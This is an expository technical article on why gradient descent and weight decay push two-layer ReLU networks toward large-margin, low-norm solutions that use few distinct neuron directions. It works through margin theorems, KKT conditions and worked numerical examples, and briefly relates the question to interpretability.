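# Why two-layer neural networks trained to a large margin or a small weight norm use few distinct neurons, and what that says about features

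## Two-layer networks, margins and three ways to count neurons

In a two-layer neural network, each hidden neuron computes one value from the input, and the network outputs a weighted sum of these values. Practitioners often use far more hidden neurons than the task requires, and after training many of them are near-copies of one another or close to zero. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to fit numerical targets on two-dimensional inputs, and the neurons lined up along a small number of directions. Two bodies of theory bear on why this happens. The first is about how gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to move toward networks that classify their training data by a large margin. The second is about the networks of smallest total weight that fit given data, and when finitely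 many neurons are enough to represent them.

The number of distinct neurons also matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the mechanisms inside networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether knowing how a model works makes it safer. Researchers must first decide which units to study, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that wrong assumptions about the units will make the analysis fail. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but one neuron often responds to several concepts, so the field moved to "features". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a feature may mean a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for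 extracting features, do not resolve this ambiguity, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that their features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. If training favours few distinct neurons, the units might be countable and separable from one another. Whether countable units are also separable is an open question, and answering it requires exact definitions.

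### The network

The formula for a two-layer ReLU network is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x + bⱼ)₊

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and (z)₊ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The symbol θ denotes all the weights and biases together, and the width of the network is its number of hidden neurons.

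The equation wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0 divides the input space in two. The neuron outputs zero on one side, and on the other its output grows with distance from the boundary. A hidden neuron therefore detects whether an input lies in a particular half-space, and aⱼ sets how much a detection adds to or subtracts from the network's output. With w = (3, −1), b = 1 and a = 2, the input x = (1, 2) gives w·x + b = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the neuron contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The input x = (0, 2) gives −1, so the neuron contributes nothing. The network's output changes slope along the boundary, and this change is called the neuron's kink.

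Neurons in a two-layer network share no parameters, and Bach and Chizat (2021) build their analysis in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* on this fact. The output is a sum of each neuron's separate contribution, so it makes sense to ask what each neuron adds and whether one neuron could replace two. This separation fails in networks with more hidden layers.

### Labels, loss and training

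In binary classification, every training input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) is the network's prediction. The product yᵢ f(xᵢ) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A dataset is separable by a network if some choice of weights makes all these products positive. This is a weaker condition than linear separability, which requires a single weighted sum of the input coordinates to classify every point correctly. For example, no single threshold separates the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, but the three-neuron network 2(x)₊ + 2(−x)₊ − (0·x + 1)₊ outputs 1, −1 and 1 on them.

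The usual training objective for this task is the logistic loss,

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)))

A point with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0 has a logistic loss of 0.693. The loss is 0.313 at 1, 0.018 at 4 and about 0.0001 at 9. It never reaches zero, so on separable data larger outputs can always reduce it further. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) give a short proof that this makes the weights of a linear predictor grow without limit. They flip the signs of inputs where necessary so that all labels are +1, and take any separating weight vector w*. The inner product of w* with the gradient of the loss is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite weights. Since gradient descent with a suitable step size drives the gradient to zero, the weights must grow without limit.

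Gradient descent is the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples at each step. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, because it is easier to analyse.

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so each step of gradient descent also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. The penalty keeps the weights from growing without bound, because it rises with the square of their size while the logistic loss has less and less room to fall.

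None of this determines a single network. Liang and colleagues' example has four parameters per neuron, 4,000 in all, and when parameters far outnumber data points, many settings typically fit the data equally well. A two-point example shows this. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labels are +1, and the networks have no biases. Network A has one neuron with w = (1, 1) and a = 1. Network B has two, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and both output weights 1. Both networks output 1 on both training points, so they have the same loss. But at the new input (1, −1), A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

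A and B fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one we get. Researchers call its systematic tendency to produce some equally good fits rather than others its implicit bias. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports the common belief that this bias is a key reason overparameterized networks, those with more parameters than training examples, still do well on data they were not trained on.

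### Homogeneity and the normalized margin

If we multiply every parameter of the neuron above by 3, we get w = (9, −3), b = 3 and a = 6. At x = (1, 2) the bracket is now 9 − 6 + 3 = 6 and the neuron contributes 6 · 6 = 36, nine times the old value of 4. One factor of 3 comes from the bracket and the other from the output weight. The same happens to every neuron, so scaling all parameters by any c > 0 multiplies f(x) by c². A network is homogeneous of order L if scaling all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L, so a two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous of order 2.

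Adding a trainable constant to the output breaks this property. If the constant is 1, tripling all the parameters takes the example's output from 5 to 36 + 3 = 39, where homogeneity would require 45. Vardi gives the general rule that a feedforward ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no skip connections (paths that carry the input around a layer) and no biases beyond the first hidden layer.

Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network can lower its loss without changing its predicted class at any input. Doubling the weights of network A raises its outputs from 1 to 4 and lowers its loss per point from 0.313 to 0.018. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that under gradient flow the loss of such a network goes to zero and its weight norm to infinity, provided that the loss falls below a threshold at some moment. For the logistic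 loss the threshold can be log 2 ≈ 0.693, because if the total loss is below log 2, so is the loss on each training point, and the network then classifies every point correctly.

With the norm running off to infinity, only the direction of θ can settle down, and comparing directions takes a measure that ignores scale. The margin of a network on a dataset is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ), the score of its worst-classified point. By itself it is useless for comparison: multiply the weights by 10 and it rises a hundredfold. Lyu and Li therefore divide by the norm to the power L, which gives the normalized margin

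γ̄(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L

Scaling the weights by c now multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c^L, so the ratio doesn't change. Network A has squared norm 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and normalized margin 1/3. Network B has squared norm 4 and normalized margin 1/4. The one-neuron network, A, therefore has the larger normalized margin, although both networks have the same loss. Rescaling A's weights to a = 1.19 and w = (0.84, 0.84) leaves its function unchanged, lowers its squared norm to 2.83 and raises its normalized margin to 0.354.

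Maximizing the normalized margin γ̄ is the same as minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i, because rescaling any separating two-layer network so that its smallest yᵢ f(xᵢ) is exactly 1 makes its squared norm 1/γ̄. This squared norm is 3 for A and 4 for B. Gradient flow is guaranteed only to converge in direction to a point that meets the problem's first-order conditions (a KKT point), which may not be the minimum.

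For a linear predictor w·x, the margin divided by ‖w‖ is the distance from the nearest training point to the decision boundary. For a ReLU network, as Vardi stresses, the maximization is over parameters, so the normalized margin should not be read as a distance in input space. Lyu and Li point out that the normalized margin divided by a Lipschitz constant (a bound on how fast the output can change with the input) is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

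### What to do with the biases

The norm ‖θ‖² depends on whether it includes the biases. A bias can be treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, in which case it counts like any other weight. Soudry and colleagues note that the standard support vector machine, the classical maximum-margin linear classifier, instead leaves out the squared bias b². The one-dimensional neuron (x − 10)₊ with output weight 1 has squared norm 1 + 1 + 100 = 102 if the bias counts and 2 if it does not, so including biases heavily penalizes kinks far from the origin.

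Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, observe that the margin theorems of Lyu and Li include the hidden biases in the norm, whereas engineers have usually excluded biases from weight decay. They also show that this choice affects how many neurons a solution needs. For one-dimensional data with at least three label switches (and a mild condition on where the origin lies), the least-norm classifier is unique and has the fewest possible kinks if the norm includes biases. If the norm excludes them, there are in general infinitely many least-norm classifiers, some with more kinks than necessary. From here on, the norm includes biases unless a result explicitly excludes them.

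### Three counts

"The network uses few neurons" can mean at least three things. For example, a network might have one-dimensional input and six hidden neurons. A neuron's direction is its input weight and bias, (w, b), scaled to length one.

| Neuron | a | w | b | Direction | Contribution at x = 0.5 | Contribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 8 |
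| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Five neurons have non-zero weights, and these are the active neurons. They have only three distinct directions, and this number is the effective width. Two neurons fire at x = 0.5, four at x = 2 and one at x = −1, so the third count depends on the input even when the weights are fixed. The theory of margins and norms concerns the first two counts.

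Many people call a neuron "active" when it fires. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, instead use the word in the sense of the first count, based on the sizes of the weights. They find that the number of active neurons varies with the geometry in which the training method takes its steps.

Neurons with a common direction merge because of an identity that Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, write down for any α > 0:

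a₁(α w·x)₊ + a₂(w·x)₊ = (αa₁ + a₂)(w·x)₊

In the table, neurons 1 and 2 together compute 5(x)₊, neurons 3 and 4 compute 3(x − 1)₊, and the whole network is 5(x)₊ + 3(x − 1)₊ + (−x)₊. Three neurons can therefore compute the same function as the original six. Neuron 5 has its kink at 0, like neurons 1 and 2, but it is active on the other side, so it can't be merged with them because the factor α must be positive. Counting kinks therefore gives two, one fewer than the effective width.

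A trained network is messier than the table. Liang and colleagues observe that the neurons often fall into two groups, one close to zero with a negligible effect on the output and one with sizeable weights along a few directions. An effective width measured in an experiment therefore depends on the cut-offs chosen for "close to zero" and "same direction". Xu and colleagues also describe static neurons, which fire on none of the training inputs. These get no gradient from the loss, so their direction never changes. Weight decay slowly shrinks them toward zero. Without it, they stay the same size while the rest of the network grows, so their share of the norm falls.

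There is also a reason to expect theorems about the second count rather than the first. Neurons 1 and 2 have squared norms 2 and 8, for a total of 10. The single neuron with a = w = √5 and b = 0 computes their sum, 5(x)₊, and its squared norm is also 10. Splitting a neuron into scaled copies of itself changes neither the function nor the norm, so the normalized margin stays the same. So a small norm or a large margin can restrict how many directions a wide network uses, but not how many neurons share each direction.

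## What gradient descent on a homogeneous network converges to

On separable data the weights of a linear predictor w·x grow without limit, so what remains to find out is the direction they take. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, from any starting point and with any step size below a bound that depends on the data, produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

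Here t is the number of steps, and ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 on every training point. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost every dataset it stays bounded. The leading term ŵ log t therefore outgrows it, and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The logarithm already appears with a single training point, x = 1 with label +1, under the exponential loss e^(−w), which the logistic loss approaches when outputs are large. Gradient flow obeys dw/dt = e^(−w), and from w = 0 its solution is w = log(1 + t). The weight grows like log t because each increase in the weight shrinks the gradient, and the loss falls like 1/t.

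With several points, the negative gradient is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each weighted by exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), so points with smaller margins get more weight. If two points have margins 10 and 12, the second gets 14% of the weight of the first. After w triples, the margins are 30 and 36, and the second gets 0.25%. In the limit, only the points with the smallest margin, the support vectors, still move w, so its direction must be a non-negative combination of their yᵢxᵢ. For a linear predictor, only the maximum-margin separator has this property.

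Soudry and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks in one restricted case, where we train only one layer and every neuron eventually stops switching on or off at the training points. The outputs on those points are then linear in the trained weights, so the linear theorem applies. When we train both layers of a two-layer network, the output contains products of trained weights and the problem is no longer convex.

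### The theorem for homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li handled the case where all layers train. They assumed that:

- the output is locally Lipschitz in the weights (small changes in the weights cause proportionately small changes in the output) and obeys a chain rule, as ReLU networks do;
- the network is homogeneous of some order L;
- the loss has an exponential tail, like the exponential loss, the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy;
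- at some time t₀ the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. For the exponential loss, summed over the data, this means a loss below 1.

The theorem requires no assumption about the width, the initial weights or the distribution of the data. But it relies heavily on the assumption that training reaches t₀, and it applies only from then on. Whether training ever reaches t₀ is a separate problem.

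The margin problem is

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i

Under gradient flow, Lyu and Li showed, every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ lies along the direction of a KKT point of this problem. A limit point is a direction that the weights come arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. A KKT point satisfies the constraints and has multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

λᵢ (yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for all i

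The equation for θ, called stationarity, makes the weight vector a non-negative combination of the gradients at the training points, just as ŵ is a combination of support vectors. The equation for λᵢ, called complementary slackness, allows only points that meet their constraint exactly to contribute to this combination. Where a ReLU sits exactly at its threshold, the gradient does not exist, and the conditions can use any element of the Clarke subdifferential instead, which consists of the limits of nearby gradients and the averages of those limits.

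In the two-point example, the rescaled network A has a = 1.19 and w = (0.84, 0.84), and it outputs exactly 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). With both multipliers equal to 0.707, the stationarity equation for the output weight is 0.707 × 0.84 + 0.707 × 0.84 = 1.19, and the equation for each input weight is 0.707 × 1.19 = 0.84. Network A is therefore a KKT point. Network B is also a KKT point, with both multipliers equal to 1, although its norm is larger. Vardi notes that a KKT point need not even be a local optimum.

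Lyu and Li show that being a KKT point is equivalent to solving a linear maximum-margin problem. The inputs to this problem are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed at the limiting weights for each training point, and the limiting weights are the maximum-margin solution. (For ReLU networks this holds for some choice of gradient at the thresholds.) The limit therefore has the largest margin possible with the features the network ended up with, but a different set of features might allow a larger one.

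### Why the margin does not fall after fitting

The argument rests on an identity that Euler found for homogeneous functions. If f(cθ) = c^L f(θ) for every c > 0, differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

⟨∇f(θ), θ⟩ = L f(θ)

The neuron from the previous section, with a = 2, w = (3, −1) and b = 1, outputs 4 at x = (1, 2). The derivatives of the output with respect to a, w and b are 2, (2, 4) and 2. Their inner product with the weights is 2·2 + (3·2 − 1·4) + 1·2 = 8, which is twice the output, as expected for L = 2.

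To keep the loss apart from the order L, write ℒ for the loss. Let qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ), let q_min be the smallest of these, and let ρ = ‖θ‖. With the exponential loss, ℒ = Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ). The normalized margin q_min/ρ^L can dip for short stretches of training, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed margin instead:

γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / ρ^L

The numerator of the smoothed margin is at most q_min and at least q_min − log n, where n is the number of training points. As the outputs grow, this gap of at most log n becomes negligible relative to q_min. A network in the direction of the rescaled A has a normalized margin of 0.354 at every scale. Its smoothed margin is 0.284 at ρ² = 10, where the loss is 0.058, and 0.347 at ρ² = 100, where the loss is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶.

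Now apply Euler's identity to each term of the loss. This gives

⟨θ, −∇ℒ⟩ = L Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ)

The inequality holds because every qᵢ is at least q_min, which is at least log(1/ℒ). After t₀ the loss is below 1, so the right side is positive and the norm keeps growing.

Let φ be the angle between θ and the direction of motion −∇ℒ. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇ℒ‖², and the norm grows at the rate ‖∇ℒ‖ cos φ. Combining these rates with the inequality above gives

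d/dt log log(1/ℒ) ≥ L ‖∇ℒ‖ / (ρ cos φ)

d/dt (L log ρ) = L ‖∇ℒ‖ cos φ / ρ

The logarithm of the smoothed margin is the difference between log log(1/ℒ) and L log ρ. Its rate of change is therefore at least

(L ‖∇ℒ‖ / ρ) · (1/cos φ − cos φ)

Since cos φ lies between 0 and 1, this is never negative. It is zero only when the weights move straight outward, which leaves their direction, and so the classifier, unchanged. Whenever the flow turns the weight vector, the smoothed margin increases. Training can therefore still increase the smoothed margin after the network has fitted the data, rather than only scaling up the weights.

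### Why the norm diverges and the limit is a KKT point

Since the smoothed margin never falls below its value at t₀, the norm cannot be large unless the loss is small. For a two-layer network this means ρ² ≤ log(1/ℒ)/γ̃(t₀). Combining this bound with the inequality for ⟨θ, −∇ℒ⟩ gives

−dℒ/dt ≥ 4 γ̃(t₀) ℒ² log(1/ℒ)

The right side is positive at any loss between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot settle at a positive value and must go to zero, which requires the outputs, and hence the weights, to grow without bound. The same calculation shows that for a two-layer network the loss falls like 1/(t log t) and the norm grows like √(log t). For general order L, Lyu and Li proved matching upper and lower bounds of the form 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) for the loss and (log t)^(1/L) for the norm.

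Next, measure progress by log ρ instead of by time. Dividing the two growth rates shows that

d log γ̃ / d log ρ ≥ L tan² φ

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest attainable normalized margin, so its total growth is limited. Suppose that in the two-point example γ̃ is 0.1 at t₀. The best possible value is 0.354, so log γ̃ can rise by at most log 3.54 = 1.26, and the integral of tan² φ over log ρ is at most half that, 0.63. Since log ρ goes to infinity, the integral would be infinite if φ stayed above some fixed positive angle. There must therefore be arbitrarily late times when the weights and the negative gradient are almost parallel.

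At such a moment the weights nearly satisfy the stationarity equation, because −∇ℒ is a non-negative combination of the gradients yᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ), with coefficients exp(−qᵢ). Complementary slackness follows from the exponential, as it did for the linear predictor. As the outputs grow, the coefficient of any point whose margin exceeds the smallest by a fixed proportion becomes negligible relative to that of the point with the smallest margin.

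The weights therefore pass through better and better approximate KKT points. Lyu and Li showed that every limit direction is the limit of a sequence of such points, and a known theorem on approximate KKT points implies that this limit is an exact KKT point.

These results are for gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li's result for finite steps requires a sufficiently small step size and a network that is twice continuously differentiable away from θ = 0. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, so for the two-layer ReLU network the theorem covers only gradient flow. They listed the extension to non-smooth networks as an open problem.

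### Convergence of the direction itself

Lyu and Li's theorem allows the direction of the weights to keep moving between several limit points. They gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function, a variant of the "Mexican hat" from optimization theory, on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this cannot happen for ordinary networks. They assume that the output is definable in an o-minimal structure, a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation. Any network made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfies this condition.

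Their proof bounds the distance that θ/‖θ‖ travels. Once the smoothed margin is close enough to its final value, the length of the remaining path is at most a finite quantity that depends only on how much margin is left to gain. The whole path therefore has finite length, so it has an endpoint. Together with Lyu and Li's theorem, this shows that for two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, the direction of the weights converges to the direction of a KKT point.

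If θ/‖θ‖ converges, so does each neuron's share (aⱼ, wⱼ, bⱼ)/‖θ‖. The neurons whose shares have nonzero limits are the active neurons, and their number is the effective width at the end of training. The weights of an inactive neuron may still grow, as long as they grow more slowly than ‖θ‖.

The argument above shows that the angle φ becomes small at infinitely many moments, but in principle φ could grow again between them. Ji and Telgarsky also proved that φ converges to zero if the gradients of the network's outputs are locally Lipschitz. Networks with squared ReLU neurons, (z)₊², satisfy this condition, but ordinary ReLU networks do not, because the gradient jumps when a neuron switches on.

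For squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs, Ji and Telgarsky used this alignment to show that the limiting margin is the best one obtainable by redistributing weight among the neurons' final directions, so it is poor if those directions are poor. They also bounded how far it can fall below the largest margin possible at any width, which Chizat and Bach study for infinitely wide networks. If at some time every neuron is within ε of its final direction, and every direction in the input space has a neuron of each sign within ε, then the limiting margin is at most 4ε below that optimum for inputs of length at most 1.

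The condition is hard to meet in high dimensions. With ε = 0.05, about 63 neurons of each sign are enough to cover a circle, but covering the directions of a ten-dimensional space takes more than 10¹¹. Even with that many, the guarantee would allow the margin to fall short by 0.2, when no margin can exceed 1.

Ji and Telgarsky's experiments suggest that the direction of the weights also converges outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay. One was a version of AlexNet without biases, which made it homogeneous, and the other was a standard DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections. When they plotted the normalized margins of all the training examples, the curves levelled off in both networks.

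### Other step geometries

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same with length measured in some other norm. With the sum of absolute values (ℓ1), it changes one weight at a time and is called coordinate descent. With the largest absolute value (ℓ∞), it changes every weight by the same amount and is called sign descent. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with infinitely small steps and the same assumptions on the network. It proves that any limit point of the weights' direction lies along a KKT point of the margin problem, with ‖θ‖ measured in the method's norm. The theorem does not establish that the direction converges.

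The choice of norm changes what the theory predicts about neurons. Splitting the neuron of a single-neuron network into two equal copies, each with all its weights divided by √2, leaves the function unchanged but may change the norm.

| Method | Norm | Squared norm after the split | Normalized margin after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | doubles | halves |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | unchanged | unchanged |
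| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | halves | doubles |

Maximizing the ℓ1 margin therefore favours few active neurons, while maximizing the ℓ∞-normalized margin favours spreading the same function over all available neurons. Gradient descent favours neither. These claims are about the maximum margins, but the theorem guarantees only KKT points. Jacobs and Montúfar proved a similar result for mirror flow, another family of methods with a non-Euclidean geometry.

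Practitioners mostly use Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell apart two handwritten digits from the MNIST image dataset. Right after Adam reached perfect training accuracy, it behaved like sign descent and raised the ℓ∞-normalized margin. It began to raise the Euclidean margin that gradient descent raises only later, when the loss was below 10⁻⁷. An ordinary training run would have stopped before then, so the Euclidean theory is a poor guide to networks trained with Adam.

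### Nearly homogeneous networks and large steps

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that are only nearly homogeneous, such as a two-layer network with a trainable constant c added to its output. The extension requires Euler's identity to hold up to an error of lower order than ‖θ‖^L. The constant c meets this requirement because ⟨∇f, θ⟩ is 2f − c instead of 2f, and the error |c| is at most ‖θ‖, while the output can grow like ‖θ‖². The result also covers residual connections and activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but not normalization layers or softmax attention, so it does not apply to the standard transformer.

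A network with an output constant must meet a stricter condition on fitting the data. Cai and colleagues use the average loss over the n training points, for which the threshold is 1/n in the homogeneous case and exp(−‖θ‖)/n with an output constant. For two data points and a weight norm of 5, the network must reach a loss of 0.0034 instead of 0.5. Once gradient flow passes the threshold, a modified margin increases, the weight norm diverges and the direction of the weights converges.

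Cai and colleagues also identify the limit as a KKT point, but of a different margin problem. They replace f with its leading part, the limit of f(rθ)/r^L as the scale r grows. In a two-layer network, the leading part omits the output constant c, because c grows only in proportion to r while the rest of the output grows like r². Their KKT result requires a network that is continuously differentiable in its weights, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

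With a large step size, training often enters a regime known as the edge of stability, in which the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling in the long run. Cai and colleagues allow gradient descent with any fixed step size η, provided that the loss at some point drops below a threshold proportional to 1/η. The curvature of an exponential loss shrinks as the loss does, so a step that is too large early in training becomes harmless later. Their theorem applies only after the unstable phase and requires a twice differentiable network, so, like Lyu and Li's result for small steps, it excludes ReLU networks trained with finite steps. Jacobs and Montúfar cite a recent extension that gives a margin result for the edge-of-stability regime itself.

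### Whether training gets there in time

All these limits are reached only as training time goes to infinity, so a network trained for a finite time may still be far from them. For a linear predictor, Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t while the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/log t, and they constructed data on which the gap shrinks no faster. Halving such a gap requires squaring the number of steps, so a run that took a thousand steps to reach a given gap needs a million to halve it.

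Measured margins can also be far from converged after long training. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) it was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they instead increased the learning rate as the loss fell, to offset the shrinking gradient, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs. The first margin was therefore only about 15% of one that the same kind of network can attain, and even the second may be well below the maximum. In the second run, the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

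The smoothed margin starts to rise at t₀, as soon as the loss falls below the threshold, so the bias acts throughout the late phase of training. Lyu and Li also proved a finite-time version of their theorem, in which the weights pass through an approximate KKT point after a bounded time. For linear predictors, Vardi reports a result by Shamir that training reaches a sufficiently large margin on a sufficiently large part of the data much sooner than it reaches the maximum margin on all of it. That is enough to explain why the classifier does well on new data, but it helps less to explain why neurons share directions, since a good margin on most points does not force them to.

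In Soudry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, continuing to train a convolutional network that had almost fit its training data improved its accuracy only slightly. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the norm of the last layer grew from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, and the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, so someone watching only that loss would have stopped training. The theory predicts this rise, because the loss on each misclassified image grows with the weights. The slow improvement in accuracy is consistent with a growing margin, although Soudry and colleagues did not measure this network's margin.

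The initial weights also influence the result of finite training, which the asymptotic theorems do not capture. Vardi describes a study of diagonal linear networks, in which each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight. As training time goes to infinity, these networks favour sparse predictors whatever their initial weights. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, and the initial weights are large relative to that loss, the networks instead favour predictors with a small Euclidean norm, a bias that does not promote sparsity.

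Tsilivis and colleagues saw something similar in two-layer ReLU networks trained on labels from a much narrower network. Smaller initial weights led to larger final margins. They also ran gradient descent until the network fitted the data and then switched to coordinate descent, the method that should suit a narrow target best. The switch improved test accuracy only marginally, while networks trained by coordinate descent from the start did considerably better. In these experiments, training before t₀ mattered more for test accuracy than the growth of the margin afterwards.

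## What the first-order conditions say about individual neurons

For a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) considers training with finite steps and random minibatches, including on nonsmooth networks. It shows that if the normalized margin stays positive in the limit, the limit directions are again KKT directions. In a two-layer network, the stationarity equation for the full weight vector splits into a separate pair of equations for each neuron, and these equations limit how many directions the neurons can take.

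### One pair of equations per neuron

Take f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x)₊, with any bias folded into wⱼ as the weight of a constant input. The derivative of f(xᵢ) with respect to aⱼ is (wⱼ·xᵢ)₊. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼxᵢ if the neuron is on for xᵢ and zero if it is off. Stationarity therefore becomes

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

aⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ (wⱼ·xᵢ)₊

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on for xᵢ and 0 if it is off. If xᵢ lies exactly at the neuron's threshold, sᵢⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1. The multipliers λᵢ are the same for all neurons and are the only connection between their equations.

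We take the inner product of the first equation with wⱼ. In all three cases sᵢⱼ(wⱼ·xᵢ) equals (wⱼ·xᵢ)₊, so the right side becomes aⱼ times the right side of the second equation. This gives ‖wⱼ‖² = aⱼ², or |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖. Gradient flow approaches this balance gradually. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, use the fact that ‖wⱼ‖² − aⱼ² stays constant for each neuron throughout training. A neuron that starts with ‖wⱼ‖ = 3 and aⱼ = 1 keeps a difference of 8, but once aⱼ has reached 100, ‖wⱼ‖ is about 100.04.

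Suppose next that two active neurons j and k are on for the same training points and off for all the others, with no point at either threshold. Their sums are then the same vector,

g = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the points for which they are on,

and wⱼ = aⱼg while wₖ = aₖg. The balance condition implies that g has length one. The output weights must have the same sign, because otherwise wⱼ and wₖ would point in opposite directions and could not be on for the same points. The two neurons therefore share a direction and a sign, and we can merge them into one.

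Two active neurons with the same activation pattern are parallel even when some data points lie exactly at the threshold. In that case, wⱼ/aⱼ equals g plus a linear combination of the threshold points, and it is perpendicular to each of them. The only vector that meets both conditions is the projection of g onto the space perpendicular to those points. The effective width at a KKT point is therefore at most the number of activation patterns the data allow, whatever the width of the network.

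### Why the limit is weak

For n training points in general position and neurons with d input weights and no biases, the number of patterns is 2 Σₖ C(n−1, k), where k runs from 0 to d − 1 and C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n − 1 objects. With 100 points in the plane, this is 200. With 1,000 points and ten weights per neuron, it is about 5 × 10²¹, so the limit places no practical restriction on a network with thousands of neurons. When the inputs are linearly independent, as they usually are if d is at least n, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible.

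A KKT point can use more directions than there are training points. Take four perpendicular inputs of length one, all with label +1, and six neurons, one for each pair of inputs. The neuron for xᵢ and xₖ has w = 0.486(xᵢ + xₖ) and a = 0.687. Each input activates three neurons that contribute 1/3 each, so the output is exactly 1, and both neuron equations hold with every λᵢ equal to 0.707. This KKT point has six directions for four inputs. The same construction with twenty inputs and groups of ten gives up to 184,756 directions, although a single neuron along the sum of the inputs would fit the data with a smaller norm.

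Least-norm solutions need fewer directions, since there is always one with at most n, as a later section shows. The KKT conditions are also much more restrictive when the inputs are one-dimensional.

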